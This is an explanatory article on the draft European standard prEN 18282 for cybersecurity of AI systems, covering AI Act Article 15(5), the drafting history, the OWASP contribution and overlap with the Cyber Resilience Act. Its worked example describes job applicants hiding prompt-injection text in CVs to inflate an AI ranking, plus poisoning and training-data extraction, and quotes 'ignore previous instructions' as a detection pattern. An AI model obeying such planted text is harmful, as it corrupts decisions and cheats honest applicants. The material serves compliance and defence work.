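# The draft European cybersecurity standard for AI systems (prEN 18282)

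## What the AI Act requires and how the draft came about

prEN 18282 is a draft European standard on the cybersecurity of AI systems. Its purpose is to turn one paragraph of the European Union's AI Act, Article 15(5), into requirements that a company can follow and an assessor can check. The prefix "prEN" marks a European standard still in draft. Behind it stand two organisations, CEN and CENELEC, whose members are the national standards bodies and electrotechnical committees of 34 countries, such as DIN in Germany and BSI in Britain. They opened the text, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), subtitled "Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems", to public comment on 7 May 2026.

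The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, and most of its technical duties apply to systems it calls high-risk. A system can be high-risk because it is used in one of the eight areas listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. It can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product already covered by EU safety law, such as a medical device. The duties fall mainly on the provider, the person or body that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. Articles 9 to 15 set the requirements for the system itself, including risk management, data governance and human oversight.

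### Article 15(5), element by element

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to maintain it throughout their life cycle. Paragraph 5 covers cybersecurity in three sentences.

Article 15(5) first requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their vulnerabilities. The word "attempts" limits this duty to deliberate interference. Errors and faults that arise without an attacker fall under Article 15(4), on robustness, for which the Commission has ordered separate standards. The vulnerabilities need not be specific to AI. The duty covers an attacker who uses a stolen administrator password to replace the model, as well as one who fools the model with a doctored image.

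Read alone, the duty of resilience would not cover theft, because someone who copies a system's training data or parameters alters nothing. The list of attacks at the end of the paragraph does cover it. prEN 18282 also covers theft through its definition of "cybersecurity for AI systems", which includes attempts to compromise a system's security properties. The definition comes from Recital 76, in the Act's preamble. The recital refers to "malicious" third parties, while the article refers to "unauthorised" ones. A researcher who probes a system uninvited is unauthorised but may mean no harm. The difference probably matters little in practice, since the draft's introduction uses "unauthorized".

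The Act requires technical solutions for cybersecurity to be appropriate to the relevant circumstances and risks, without fixing a level of security. For example, a model that ranks job applications is more exposed because it constantly takes in documents from strangers, but a successful attack on a model that balances load inside a closed power network could do far more damage. Under Article 8, providers must also take account of the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), the order under which CEN and CENELEC work, defines the state of the art as a developed stage of technical capability that practitioners accept as good practice. This does not necessarily include research still at the experimental stage, so providers need not install every defence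 that has worked in a laboratory. The limit matters for AI security because many of the defences in the literature have had little use outside it.

Then comes the list. For vulnerabilities specific to AI, the technical solutions must include, where appropriate, measures against these things:

- data poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates the data a model learns from;
- model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with pre-trained components that go into the training;
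- adversarial examples or model evasion, meaning inputs designed to make the model err;
- confidentiality attacks, which use a system's outputs or interfaces to get at its training data, parameters or hidden instructions;
- model flaws.

The final entry differs from the others because a flaw is a weakness that an attacker might use, not an attack, and the Act does not define it. For each entry, the Act calls for measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for it. The drafters organised their central clause around the twenty-five combinations of entry and measure, with one heading for each.

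The phrase "where appropriate" gives the provider some discretion. For example, a system trained only on data its maker recorded in-house may need little protection against poisoned web pages, and the Act leaves it to the provider to justify this. A technical standard is meant to specify what evidence would be a good justification and how much resilience is enough once a measure is in place, because the Act does not.

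### What a harmonised standard does in law

Since the "New Approach" of 1985, EU product legislation has set out essential requirements in general terms, and standards bodies have supplied the technical detail. A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request to support a particular EU law. For the AI Act, the Commission requested standards in ten areas, the eighth of which is cybersecurity.

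A published standard has no special legal effect at first. The Commission reviews it against the Act and, if the standard passes, adopts a decision that cites it in the EU's gazette, the Official Journal. A system that meets a cited standard has a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must treat it as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers. In a reply published by the European Ombudsman, the Commission wrote that manufacturers who rely on a cited standard automatically count as compliant. The Commission also describes the presumption as a shift in the burden of proof, because a public authority that doubts the system has to disprove its conformity. Use of the standard is voluntary, and a provider may reach the same legal result by its own methods. It then has to show that those methods satisfy Article 15(5), and it has only the Act's three sentences to measure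 them against.

The presumption reaches no further than the standard does. That gives weight to a part of the document that looks like an appendix. Annex ZA, which fills three pages at the back of prEN 18282, maps the draft's clauses to the requirements of the Act. The Commission's request sets rules for such annexes:

- The standard must separate the clauses that a provider needs for legal compliance from those it does not.
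- Where the standard covers a requirement only in part, the annex must identify what is missing.
- Where a definition differs from the Act's, the annex must record the difference and state that the Act's version prevails.
- A standard that needs a second standard to ensure compliance must state this clearly, and it may not claim the ground that the second one covers.

The Commission asked for specifications that "comprehensively cover all elements" of Article 15(5). But the drafters of prEN 18282 wanted a text about attacks specific to AI, so they excluded conventional cybersecurity (the protection of servers, networks and ordinary software) from its scope. The duty of resilience covers both kinds of attack, whether the attacker uses a stolen password or a doctored image. If the draft covers only the AI-specific part, Annex ZA should state that the rest is not covered, and a provider would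 have to rely on another standard for a presumption of conformity on the rest or prove compliance itself. The annex is in the part of the draft that the standards bodies sell, and the free part gives only its title. The introduction does make clear that the drafters expect providers to use the text together with other harmonised standards under the Act.

### From the first request to the public enquiry

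CEN and CENELEC set up their joint technical committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021, the same year the Commission proposed the Act. Its experts come from industry, civil society and universities and join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend meetings as counsellors and observers but do not draft standards. The committee's Working Group 5, "Joint standardization on cybersecurity for AI systems", wrote prEN 18282, with the Danish standards body, DS, as secretariat.

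The Commission adopted its first standardisation request on 22 May 2023, more than a year before the Act was published, with delivery due in April 2025. A May 2022 draft of that request called for the standard to address attacks on AI-specific assets, such as training data and trained models, and also attacks on a system's other digital assets or on "the underlying ICT infrastructure". The proposal that started the present project, reproduced in BSI's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI systems*, quotes this passage, but its own scope was narrower for technical solutions. It followed the Act's text of March 2024 and named only the AI-specific attacks. The draft of May 2026 repeats that scope paragraph almost word for word, so the basic decision about what to cover dates from the start of the project.

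The German listing, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), gives 2 October 2024 as the project's start date. In September 2024, CEN and CENELEC had already reported to the Commission significant delays across the AI standards. An earlier version of the cybersecurity text was out for consultation in February 2025, two months before the original deadline for the finished standard.

On 23 June 2025 the Commission repealed the 2023 request and issued a new one. It said that the request had to reflect the Act as finally adopted, and that the technical matter was complex and novel enough to need more time. Yet the new decision set delivery for 31 August 2025, less than ten weeks later. Slides published by the Council of the European Union give the new deadline as August 2026, which would have been more realistic, but the decision itself has 2025 in two places. The decision expires on 28 February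 2027.

The request's brief section on cybersecurity requires the standard to cover Article 15(5) in full and to take "due account" of the essential requirements in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's 2024 law on the security of products with digital elements. Elsewhere, the request requires CEN and CENELEC to consider, where appropriate, the work of ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, and specifically mentions the cybersecurity standard. International standards may serve as a basis only where they fit the purpose and approach of the AI Act. Where applicable, every standard in the series must contain methods for verification and testing, along with "objectively verifiable criteria", so that someone other than a system's developer can tell whether it complies. In response, the scope of prEN 18282 commits the standard to providing "objective criteria" for deciding whether a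 given solution adequately achieves its goal.

The August deadline passed without a standard. In mid-October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted a package of measures intended to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* calls the package exceptional and temporary. One measure was to have a small group of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. CEN and CENELEC did not name the six in their announcement.

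The other measure in the October decision allows CEN and CENELEC to skip the formal vote and publish a standard if the public enquiry is positive. Normally, national bodies comment and vote on a draft at the enquiry stage, the committee revises the text in response, and the members then approve the revision in a formal vote. Under the new procedure, JTC 21 is to address the enquiry comments in the next version, which it is to start as soon as the first is published. The package applies to the standards that the Commission requested under the numbers M/593 and M/613, and the public catalogue entry for prEN 18282 lists both. So if the enquiry succeeds, the text of May 2026 could become the European standard with little change of substance, including any weakness that a national body pointed out during the summer. The Commission's review before citation would then be the main remaining check.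 The procedure has also drawn complaints about its openness, and on 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, pressed the Commission on this in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

### Where the draft stands

The enquiry opened on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after its scheduled date in the catalogue. National bodies ran their own comment periods within it; DIN, for instance, accepted comments until 15 July. If the draft becomes a European standard, all CEN and CENELEC members, including non-EU members such as Britain, Switzerland and Türkiye, must adopt it unaltered as a national standard. The AI Act's presumption of conformity comes from EU law and does not depend on these national editions.

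The public listings do not show the result of the enquiry. On 5 November 2026, the May draft was still the latest version on the German project page. No public source gives the total number of comments either. The British comment portal showed zero in July for the draft, which BSI lists as *Artificial intelligence — Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, but it counts only comments filed there and is very weak evidence of the response across 34 countries. In June 2026 the catalogue gave the publication date as 12 January 2027, and the listings show no newer date.

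*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, postponed the start of the AI Act's high-risk rules and linked Article 15 to the Cyber Resilience Act. The rules now apply to systems in the Annex III areas from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than before, as Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. For AI in products under EU safety law, they apply from 2 August 2028. Without the postponement, the rules for Annex III systems would have applied from August 2026, when the cybersecurity standard was barely through its comment period.

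One standard in the series, EN 18286, has already completed the process, and its dates give some idea of what to expect. It covers quality management, the internal procedures by which a provider keeps its compliance in order. Its enquiry began on 30 October 2025, when the catalogue entry for the draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), listed publication for 31 January 2027. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July 2026, nine months after the enquiry began and half a year ahead of the listed date, and described it as the first standard published in support of the Act. The Commission then cited it through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and the harmonised standard took legal effect on 14 October 2026, eleven weeks after publication, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU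 AI Act regulatory purposes*.

At the same pace, prEN 18282 would come out in early February 2027 and gain legal effect in late April, about seven months before the first high-risk systems have to comply in December. One precedent is weak evidence, and a quality management standard may be easier to agree on than a set of defences against attacks that are still changing. A further delay of more than about three weeks would also push publication past the expiry of the Commission's request, which has no rule for a standard that arrives late. When the 2023 request was about to expire, the Commission replaced it with a new one.

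## The drafters' view: a separate standard for attacks specific to AI

The case for a separate standard starts with how AI systems acquire their behaviour. Programmers write the rules of ordinary software, and securing it largely means keeping intruders out of the code and fixing mistakes in it. A machine-learning model gets its behaviour from data and responds to whatever input it receives. Someone who can add a document to the training data, or send the finished system a carefully worded file, may be able to change what the system does without a password or a break-in. A firewall lets the file through because the system is meant to receive files.

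The established standards for information security, the ISO/IEC 27000 series, apply to AI systems as they do to any IT system. According to OWASP AI Exchange's *General controls*, part of a free online guide to AI security, these standards fully cover the management processes an organisation needs. But an organisation that uses them for AI also has to consider attacks during development (including through suppliers of data and models), attacks through the model's input, and conventional attacks on the running system's AI assets. ISO/IEC 27005, the series' standard on risk management, mentions no threats specific to AI, so a security team could follow it without checking who wrote the training data.

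A standard also has no complete remedy to prescribe. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview* warns that security measures for AI often fall short of what engineers expect from other software. Many are expensive, and those that change how a model is trained can make it worse at its ordinary task. Their value also depends on the system. For example, a provider gains nothing by defending training data against reconstruction if the data is not sensitive. The guide reports many cases of defences against threats that did not matter.

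The drafters therefore conclude that a provider should work out which attacks matter for its own system, choose measures in proportion to the risk and write down its reasons. A fixed list of defences would be easier to assess, but it would quickly become outdated and would make some providers pay for protection they do not need.

### Where the ideas come from

Much of this reasoning was public before the project began. *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023), a report by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, set out principles for meeting Article 15 as the Commission had proposed it. Under these principles, the cybersecurity requirement applies to the AI system as a whole, not directly to the model inside it. Compliance requires a security risk assessment that takes the system's design into account. Providers should combine proven cybersecurity practices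 with AI-specific controls in one continuous approach. Because methods for securing models have limits, a provider may make up for a weak model with measures elsewhere in the system, such as having a person confirm each output.

The drafters kept the risk assessment, the focus on the whole system and the acknowledgement of limits. They left out conventional cybersecurity, which meant dropping the single approach that would have covered it together with attacks specific to AI.

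The technical content draws more on the OWASP AI Exchange. OWASP is a non-profit known for its lists of common security flaws in web software, and the AI Exchange is its open guide to threats against AI and defences against them. Rob van der Veer, Chief AI Officer at the software consultancy Software Improvement Group, founded the guide in 2022. The company's profile, *Rob van der Veer*, lists him as elected co-editor of prEN 18282.

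Van der Veer first brought the guide's material into Working Group 5 as a Dutch representative. Some participants questioned OWASP's standing because it is not an official standards body. OWASP applied to become a formal liaison organisation in January 2024, and the national members approved the request after a six-week vote, as van der Veer told OWASP's board in *CEN/CENELEC Liaison summary* (2024). A liaison can read working documents, attend meetings and submit text, for about 700 dollars a year per working group. Working Group 5 had approved the contribution by February 2025, according to van der Veer's *OWASP's role in standardization* (2025).

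The OWASP AI Exchange puts its contribution at 70 pages. The whole draft has about 55, including annexes, so the drafters must have condensed or dropped much of it. Parts of the draft still clearly resemble the OWASP guide. Annex B, a single page of recommended organisational controls, has headings for an AI management system, good software engineering practice in AI development, and the inclusion of AI in the information security management system. The guide covers the same subjects in three of its general controls, the AI program, the development program and the security program.

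OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Exchange Charter* says the Exchange aims to drive standards rather than set one. The guide's overview also claims that the guide aligns completely with prEN 18282. That makes the guide one of the best free indications of what the paid clauses contain, although the claim comes from a contributor with an interest in it.

### The four principles

The draft's introduction ends with four principles for interpreting the rest. Under Principle 1, the draft applies to high-risk AI systems, and providers of other systems can use it too. CEN-CENELEC's project summary adds that the draft is not specific to any sector, so a maker of surgical robots and a maker of exam-grading software would work from the same text. Principle 2 confines the draft to risks specific to AI. Following the draft does not relieve a provider of its duties on data governance, human oversight or fundamental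 rights, or of conventional cybersecurity requirements.

Principle 3 gives providers the most flexibility. Its premise is that techniques for securing AI are still evolving and are not equally mature or available for every type of system. Where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", the provider can use an alternative if it can justify the choice in the technical documentation that the Act requires for every high-risk system. For example, one defence against manipulated inputs is to train the model on examples of them. A provider that rents a model from a large AI company through an online interface may be unable to retrain it. The provider could instead filter the inputs, limit the actions that the model's output can trigger, and explain why it chose these measures.

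It is unclear how hard a provider must try before a technique counts as unattainable. The drafters mention maturity and availability but not cost, though a provider could argue that "reasonably" covers cost too. In the example, an assessor could fairly ask whether the provider had at least requested test results from the AI company, since the OWASP AI Exchange advises customers to turn any control they cannot apply themselves into a requirement on the supplier.

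The European Commission's 2023 report was stricter on this point. It accepted measures outside the model only if they effectively mitigated the risks, and it warned that some high-risk systems built on emerging AI technologies might be unable to comply. The draft's introduction does not include this warning. A provider could read Principle 3 as a promise that a justified alternative always exists, which would go further than the Act.

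Principle 3 adds to the uncertainty because it appears in the introduction, and under the usual drafting rules for European and international standards, an introduction contains no requirements. If a numbered clause requires a technique outright, a provider would have to argue that the introduction determines how to read that clause.

Principle 4 rules out guarantees. The draft aims for proportionate mitigation, based on evidence and in line with the state of the art, and the drafters accept that some attacks will still succeed. A successful attack would therefore not by itself prove that a provider had failed to follow the standard.

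### What the draft leaves out

The introduction acknowledges that AI systems depend on conventional cybersecurity but leaves that subject to existing standards and practice. The OWASP AI Exchange divides the field in a similar way, on the grounds that plenty of other guidance already explains how to protect things like a user database. A separate standard also lets machine learning specialists concentrate on what they know.

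The division is less clear in the definitions. A note to the draft's definition of cybersecurity risk includes weaknesses in an AI system's "supporting infrastructure". A provider may therefore have to record a risk that comes from a badly configured server, although the draft has no requirements for configuring servers.

The draft also leaves the risk management system required by Article 9 of the Act to a separate standard. That standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), or prEN 18228, is also a draft from May 2026. The cybersecurity draft supplies methods for finding weaknesses, threats and risks, which the provider can then consider in the general risk management process. The provider thus avoids keeping two sets of risk files, which could easily contradict each other.

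Clause 2 lists no normative references. A normative reference makes another document part of a standard's requirements, so a provider cannot meet the standard without also meeting that document. Because prEN 18282 has none, a provider can follow it without buying or applying another standard. As a result, however, its statement that conventional requirements "remain applicable" is not tied to any particular document. Annex C lists related standards on one page, for information only.

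### From circumstances to accepted risks

The method runs from Clause 5 to Clause 10, but the free part of the draft shows it only through headings and definitions. An invented example illustrates how it might apply. A small software company makes a program that ranks job applications. It fine-tunes a language model trained by another organisation, which means training it further, on CVs and hiring decisions from past customers. It sells the program to an employer, which installs it on its own servers. Recruitment is on the Act's high-risk list. The software company is the provider, and the employer is the deployer, the Act's term for someone who uses a system under their own authority.

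Clause 5 explains how threats, vulnerabilities and measures relate, which outcomes the standard requires and what the provider has to document. In ordinary security usage, a vulnerability is a weakness and a threat is something that could exploit it. Clauses 7 and 8 each end with a subclause linking vulnerabilities, threats and measures. This suggests that a provider must be able to trace every measure to the weakness it addresses, which would let an assessor spot any weakness that no measure addresses.

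Clause 6 covers the system's circumstances and assets. The drafters use "environment" for long-term physical, digital and organisational factors, and "circumstances" for short-term conditions that enable or shape a risk. The CV program's environment includes the employer's servers, the application website and the recruiters who read the ranking. A circumstance might be a graduate recruitment round in which 2,000 people apply within a week and recruiters have time to read only the top fifty CVs. A manipulated ranking does more damage during such a round than in a quiet month.

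Annex D lists the AI-specific assets and, unlike Annexes A to C, is normative, meaning it is a binding part of the standard. The two-page annex has to be bought, but the OWASP AI Exchange has a public list of twelve assets, including training data, the model's parameters, records of experiments, the model's input, text the system automatically adds to that input, and the model's intended behaviour. The most important assets for the CV program would probably be the old CVs and decisions, the fine-tuned model, the ranking instructions and the ranking itself.

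Clause 7 covers vulnerabilities. The CV program's main weakness is inherent in its purpose, because it judges applicants by text they write themselves. *ResumeShield* (2026), which proposes a defence for such programs, describes the weakness as untrusted text from candidates reaching the channel that carries the model's instructions. The provider should also record that it never saw how the original language model was trained, and that the fine-tuned model might reproduce details from old CVs.

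Clause 8 covers threats. For example, a job applicant can add text to a CV in a colour that matches the background, so a recruiter will not see it but the model will read it. *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (2025) distinguishes this from the better-known attacks in which a user coaxes a chatbot into producing forbidden content, because the applicant wants to change a decision. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched a large collection of genuine CVs (about 200,000, according to *ResumeShield*) and found hidden injections in about 1% of them. The share had risen noticeably over the previous one to two years.

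The draft defines indirect prompt injection as an attack in which someone embeds instructions in data that the system later processes. More than 90% of the injections that Zhang and colleagues found contained no explicit instruction. A hidden paragraph that only praises the applicant arguably falls outside the definition. A provider would still have to address it, because it fits the draft's broader definition of model evasion, an attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on specific inputs. But a provider that relied on the narrower definition and searched for phrases like "ignore previous instructions" would miss most of the cheating.

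Clause 9 covers which risks are relevant and which the provider may accept. At a rate of 1%, a round of 2,000 applications would include about twenty with hidden text. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, tested self-promotional text that added no new qualifications. It reliably improved an applicant's rank when the candidates were of similar quality and few of them used it. When quality varied, the text worked less well on average but occasionally lifted a weaker candidate above a stronger one. A graduate round has many similar CVs and so is close to the first case, which means the provider could hardly dismiss this risk.

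It could more easily dismiss the threat of hidden text that instructs the model to reveal old CVs. If the program cannot send data to an applicant, the instruction achieves nothing. The OWASP AI Exchange uses a similar case as an example of a theoretical threat that needs no treatment.

How serious a risk is also depends on whose losses are counted. The drafters adapted their definition of cybersecurity risk from the Cyber Resilience Act, where it means the potential for loss or disruption from an incident, and a note connects it with harm to an organisation. They also included the AI Act's definition of risk, which combines the probability and severity of harm, and their introduction mentions harm to health, safety and fundamental rights. When an applicant cheats, the employer may lose very little, because it still hires someone competent, but the person who would otherwise have had the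 interview loses out. A provider that counted only organisational losses could accept a risk that it is expected to reduce under the AI Act. The drafters may deal with this in Clause 9.3, whose heading ties risk acceptance to the system's wider risk control measures.

### The five kinds of measure

The twenty-five headings in Clause 10 pair each measure in Article 15(5) with each entry on the Act's list. They share about eleven pages, so each gets less than half a page on average, which is enough for a few requirements but not for detailed technical instructions. A further subclause on generative AI is not divided this way and takes up a page at most.

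The free part of the draft defines "detect" and "control". The other three terms come later in the alphabet, and ordinary security usage gives their meaning. Against hidden text in CVs, the five could work as follows:

- **Prevent** means stopping an attack from succeeding. The program could read only the text that a person would see on the page.
- **Detect** means identifying an attack or an attempt, during training, deployment or operation. The program could flag a file that contains more text than its pages show.
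- **Respond** means acting on an attack under way. The program could withhold a score and pass the flagged CV to a recruiter.
- **Resolve** means removing the cause and repairing the damage. The provider could correct the step that let the hidden text through, and the employer could run the ranking again.
- **Control** means limiting the consequences over time. Recruiters could read a random sample of low-ranked CVs, so that people displaced by undetected cheating still have some chance.

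"Control" is the term most likely to mislead, because most writing on security, including the OWASP AI Exchange, uses it for any countermeasure. The drafters use it more narrowly, for measures that keep a system running within acceptable risk by reducing an attack's spread, recurrence or wider impact. In one edition of CEN-CENELEC's draft, the heading for model poisoning reads "Control - Impact limitation". Such measures are needed because prevention will sometimes fail. The AI Exchange likewise advises developers to assume that prompt injection can get past every filter, and to restrict in advance what a manipulated model can do.

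The scheme suits some attacks better than others. A provider can resolve data poisoning by removing the bad examples and retraining the model. After a leak of training data, the provider can fix the vulnerability but cannot make the leaked data confidential again. Clause 10 still has a "Resolve" heading for confidentiality attacks.

### What counts as a model flaw

Neither the Act nor the free part of the draft defines a model flaw. The draft's introduction lists the "exploitation of model flaws" among the threats, and the closest test in Clause 11 is headed "Model or algorithm exploitation testing", so a flaw may lie in the algorithm as well as in the trained model. A flaw that only produces wrong answers in normal use would come under accuracy or robustness.

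On this reading, a model flaw is a weakness that comes from how developers design or train a model, and that an attacker later exploits. Suppose the CV program has learned from unpoisoned records of past decisions that people who mention a certain software package many times tend to get hired. An applicant who notices the pattern can repeat the package's name in plain sight and rise in the ranking. Testing the program with CVs that repeat the name might reveal the problem, but checking where the training data came from would not.

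Model flaws are hard to separate from evasion. The padded CV also alters the program's correct behaviour on a specific input, and the OWASP AI Exchange classes the search for loopholes in a rule-based system as evasion. Some overlap does little harm, provided one heading or the other covers the weakness. An attack that fits under no heading would be a bigger problem. The AI Exchange lists resource exhaustion, in which someone overloads a model until it becomes unavailable or very expensive to run, as one of the main threats to AI. Thousands of enormous CVs could do this to the ranking program. The drafters treat a loss of availability as a cybersecurity incident, yet Clause 10 has no heading for such attacks, and a broad reading of "model flaws" may be the easiest way to include them.

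### Measures for the CV-ranking program

For the invented program, the analysis could produce results like these. The measures come from common practice, and Clause 10 may require others.

| Asset | Vulnerability | Threat | Candidate measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ranking | The model reads CVs together with its instructions | An applicant hides text that raises the score | Read only visible text (prevent); pass suspicious CVs to a recruiter (respond) |
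| Old CVs used for fine-tuning | The model may reproduce personal details | A user questions the model to recover them | Remove names and addresses before training (prevent); limit the number of queries (control) |
| The original language model | The provider did not see its training | Someone tampers with the model before the provider obtains it | Verify the source and the file (prevent); test for unexpected behaviour (detect) |
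| Hiring decisions collected for the next version | New examples enter the training unchecked | An insider at a customer adds false examples | Compare new examples with old ones (detect); remove the false ones and retrain (resolve) |
| The learned scoring pattern | Repeated keywords count as merit | Applicants pad their CVs | Test with padded CVs (detect); retrain (resolve) |

Several of these measures depend on the employer. The provider does not run the program and may not see the incoming CVs or the rankings. It can detect and respond to an attack only through functions built into the product, reports from the employer, or instructions for use that tell the employer what to do. Clause 12 has a heading for these instructions.

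An intruder with the administrator password to the employer's servers could bypass most of these measures and replace or copy the model file. The OWASP AI Exchange counts such attacks as threats to AI, because it sorts threats by the asset they endanger, and it recommends conventional protection such as access control. The drafters set the standard's scope differently, so even if Annex D lists the model as an asset, the requirements for securing the server must come from elsewhere.

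## The view that general product security law can carry most of the load

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) is an EU law that sets security requirements for most hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network, from smart locks to payroll programs. It covers ordinary security problems such as stolen passwords and badly protected servers. Manufacturers have to assess a product's security risks, design the product to address them, fix vulnerabilities for years after the sale and sign a declaration of conformity. Many high-risk AI systems are also software products, so their providers will have to do all this anyway. On one view, a separate AI security standard would therefore add little.

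The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) argues for this view. The AI Act describes cybersecurity without defining it, and it lists attacks but gives no method for dealing with them. The CRA supplies a method, with a risk assessment, a list of required product properties and a process for handling vulnerabilities. A company that meets these requirements also meets the cybersecurity part of Article 15, and goes through one conformity assessment for both laws. Taylor Wessing expects lower costs for companies and a clear point of contact in the assessment. A practical argument for the view is that an attacker who can log in to a server doesn't need poisoned data or doctored images, so it makes sense to deal with the login first.

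Jugel, an official at the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the AI Act, divided the work differently. Jugel's 2025 slides, *The EU AI Act and cybersecurity*, assigned general rules for all digital products to the CRA and AI-specific rules to the AI Act. Jugel also promised a single assessment procedure, so the two accounts agree on the procedure but differ on whether meeting the CRA's general rules is enough to deal with attacks on AI.

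### Which AI systems are products with digital elements

The CRA applies to "products with digital elements", meaning software or hardware whose expected use involves a connection to a device or network, together with any remote data processing it depends on. The European Commission's draft *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (March 2026) gives apps and computer programs as examples. The CV-ranking program, which the employer installs on its own servers, clearly meets the definition.

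It has been less clear whether the law covers online services. DLA Piper's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) treats pure software-as-a-service, which customers use over the internet without installing anything, as generally outside the law. DIGITALEUROPE, an industry association, complained in *Towards clear guidance for remote data processing under the CRA* (2025) that the preamble seems to exclude such services while the articles are ambiguous. The Commission's March draft guidance kept some of the ambiguity, because it described offering software for "download or remote access" as supplying copies of a product. The final guidance of July 2026 is clearer. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, an installed app is a product, but software that runs remotely and that customers only access is not.

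In 2025, Taylor Wessing used recruitment software on a cloud platform as an example of the benefits of the CRA route. Under the later guidance, such software would probably fall outside the CRA, which undermines the example. The guidance is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

When part of a system runs remotely, that part belongs to the product if the manufacturer designed its software, or had it designed, and the product could not perform one of its functions without it. If the CV program runs at the employer but sends each CV to a model on the provider's own computers, that model is part of the product. If the program instead uses a model rented from a large AI company, the model is probably an outside service, because the provider did not design it. The provider would have to assess the risk of depending on that model, but would not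 be responsible for securing it as part of the product.

Other high-risk systems have no CRA route. The CRA exempts products already under EU law on medical devices, so it does not cover software that reads X-rays. Many systems in vehicles and aircraft are also outside it. The CRA also applies only to products supplied on the market. A welfare agency that builds its own system for assessing benefit claims is a provider under the AI Act, but the CRA does not apply because the agency has not supplied the system to anyone. Even if the CRA dealt with every attack, these providers would still need another way to show that they comply with Article 15(5).

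### What the essential requirements cover

Annex I of the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) contains the essential requirements. Part I begins with a general duty to give the product a level of cybersecurity appropriate to the risks. It then lists thirteen properties, which apply where the manufacturer's risk assessment shows that they are relevant:

- The product must reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities, with secure default settings and with a way to receive security updates.
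- It must control access, protect the confidentiality and integrity of data, and process only the data it needs.
- It must keep its essential functions available, even under an attack that floods it with requests, and must not disrupt other devices or networks.
- Its design must limit the points open to attack and the damage from an incident.
- It must record security-relevant activity and let users delete their data permanently.

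Part II sets out eight duties for handling vulnerabilities. The manufacturer must list the product's software components in a machine-readable file, fix vulnerabilities without delay and test the product regularly. It must have a policy for receiving reports from outside researchers, provide a contact address and share information about vulnerabilities it has fixed. It must also distribute security updates securely and, as a rule, free of charge.

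None of these specific requirements mentions training data, models or adversarial examples. The general duty in Part I is broad enough to cover them, and so is the CRA's definition of a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. But a provider that works through the list item by item will get only partial protection against the five problems listed in Article 15(5).

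| Entry in Article 15(5) | What the specific CRA requirements cover | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Access control and integrity protection for data in the product; a record of changes | False examples from people who are allowed to contribute data; data collected before the product existed |
| Model poisoning | A list of components; regular security tests; no known exploitable vulnerabilities at release | Hidden behaviour in a pre-trained model that nobody has discovered |
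| Model evasion | Fewer points open to attack; limits on the damage from an incident | Crafted inputs that arrive through the channel meant for inputs |
| Confidentiality attacks | Access control, encryption and data minimisation | Training data or model behaviour that an authorised user recovers from ordinary answers |
| Model flaws | Prompt fixes, security updates and a channel for reports | A way to look for weaknesses in what a model has learned; weaknesses that no update fully removes |

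Most of the gaps exist because the specific requirements are mainly meant to stop people from doing things without permission, while many attacks on AI use permission the attacker already has. For example, a job applicant is supposed to submit a CV, and a recruiter is supposed to question the program about candidates.

Poisoning may also happen before there is a product to protect. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reports that the final guidance does not count a manufacturer's internal systems, such as the pipelines that build and release its software, as remote data processing. The computers a provider uses to train its model would probably count as internal too. The CRA still requires secure design, development and production, so the provider cannot ignore the security of these computers, but Annex I has no specific requirement for training.

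The CRA covers more than the draft in one respect. Part I specifically requires protection of essential functions against overload attacks, and Clause 10 of prEN 18282 has no heading for this.

prEN 18282 also borrows the CRA's definition of cybersecurity risk, which combines the size of a loss with the likelihood of the incident, so a provider can measure risk on one scale for both texts. The definition fits poorly with harm to outsiders such as honest job applicants, but Recital 51 in the CRA's preamble makes up for this by stating that the risk assessment for a high-risk AI system should also consider risks to fundamental rights, as relevant.

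### Article 12 of the CRA, paragraph by paragraph

The rule that joins the two laws is in the European Union's *Article 12 High-risk AI systems* (2024). Paragraph 1 concerns products that fall under the CRA and are also high-risk AI systems. The law deems them to comply with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 on three conditions:

- The product fulfils Part I of Annex I.
- The manufacturer's processes fulfil Part II.
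- The EU declaration of conformity under the CRA demonstrates that the product achieves the level of cybersecurity protection that Article 15 requires.

The paragraph does not change the AI Act's requirements on accuracy and robustness, which the provider has to prove it meets whichever route it takes for cybersecurity. The CRA deals with security, and an AI system can fail badly with no attacker involved. If the CV program misreads Portuguese degree titles and ranks their holders too low, it may still meet every requirement in the CRA's Annex I.

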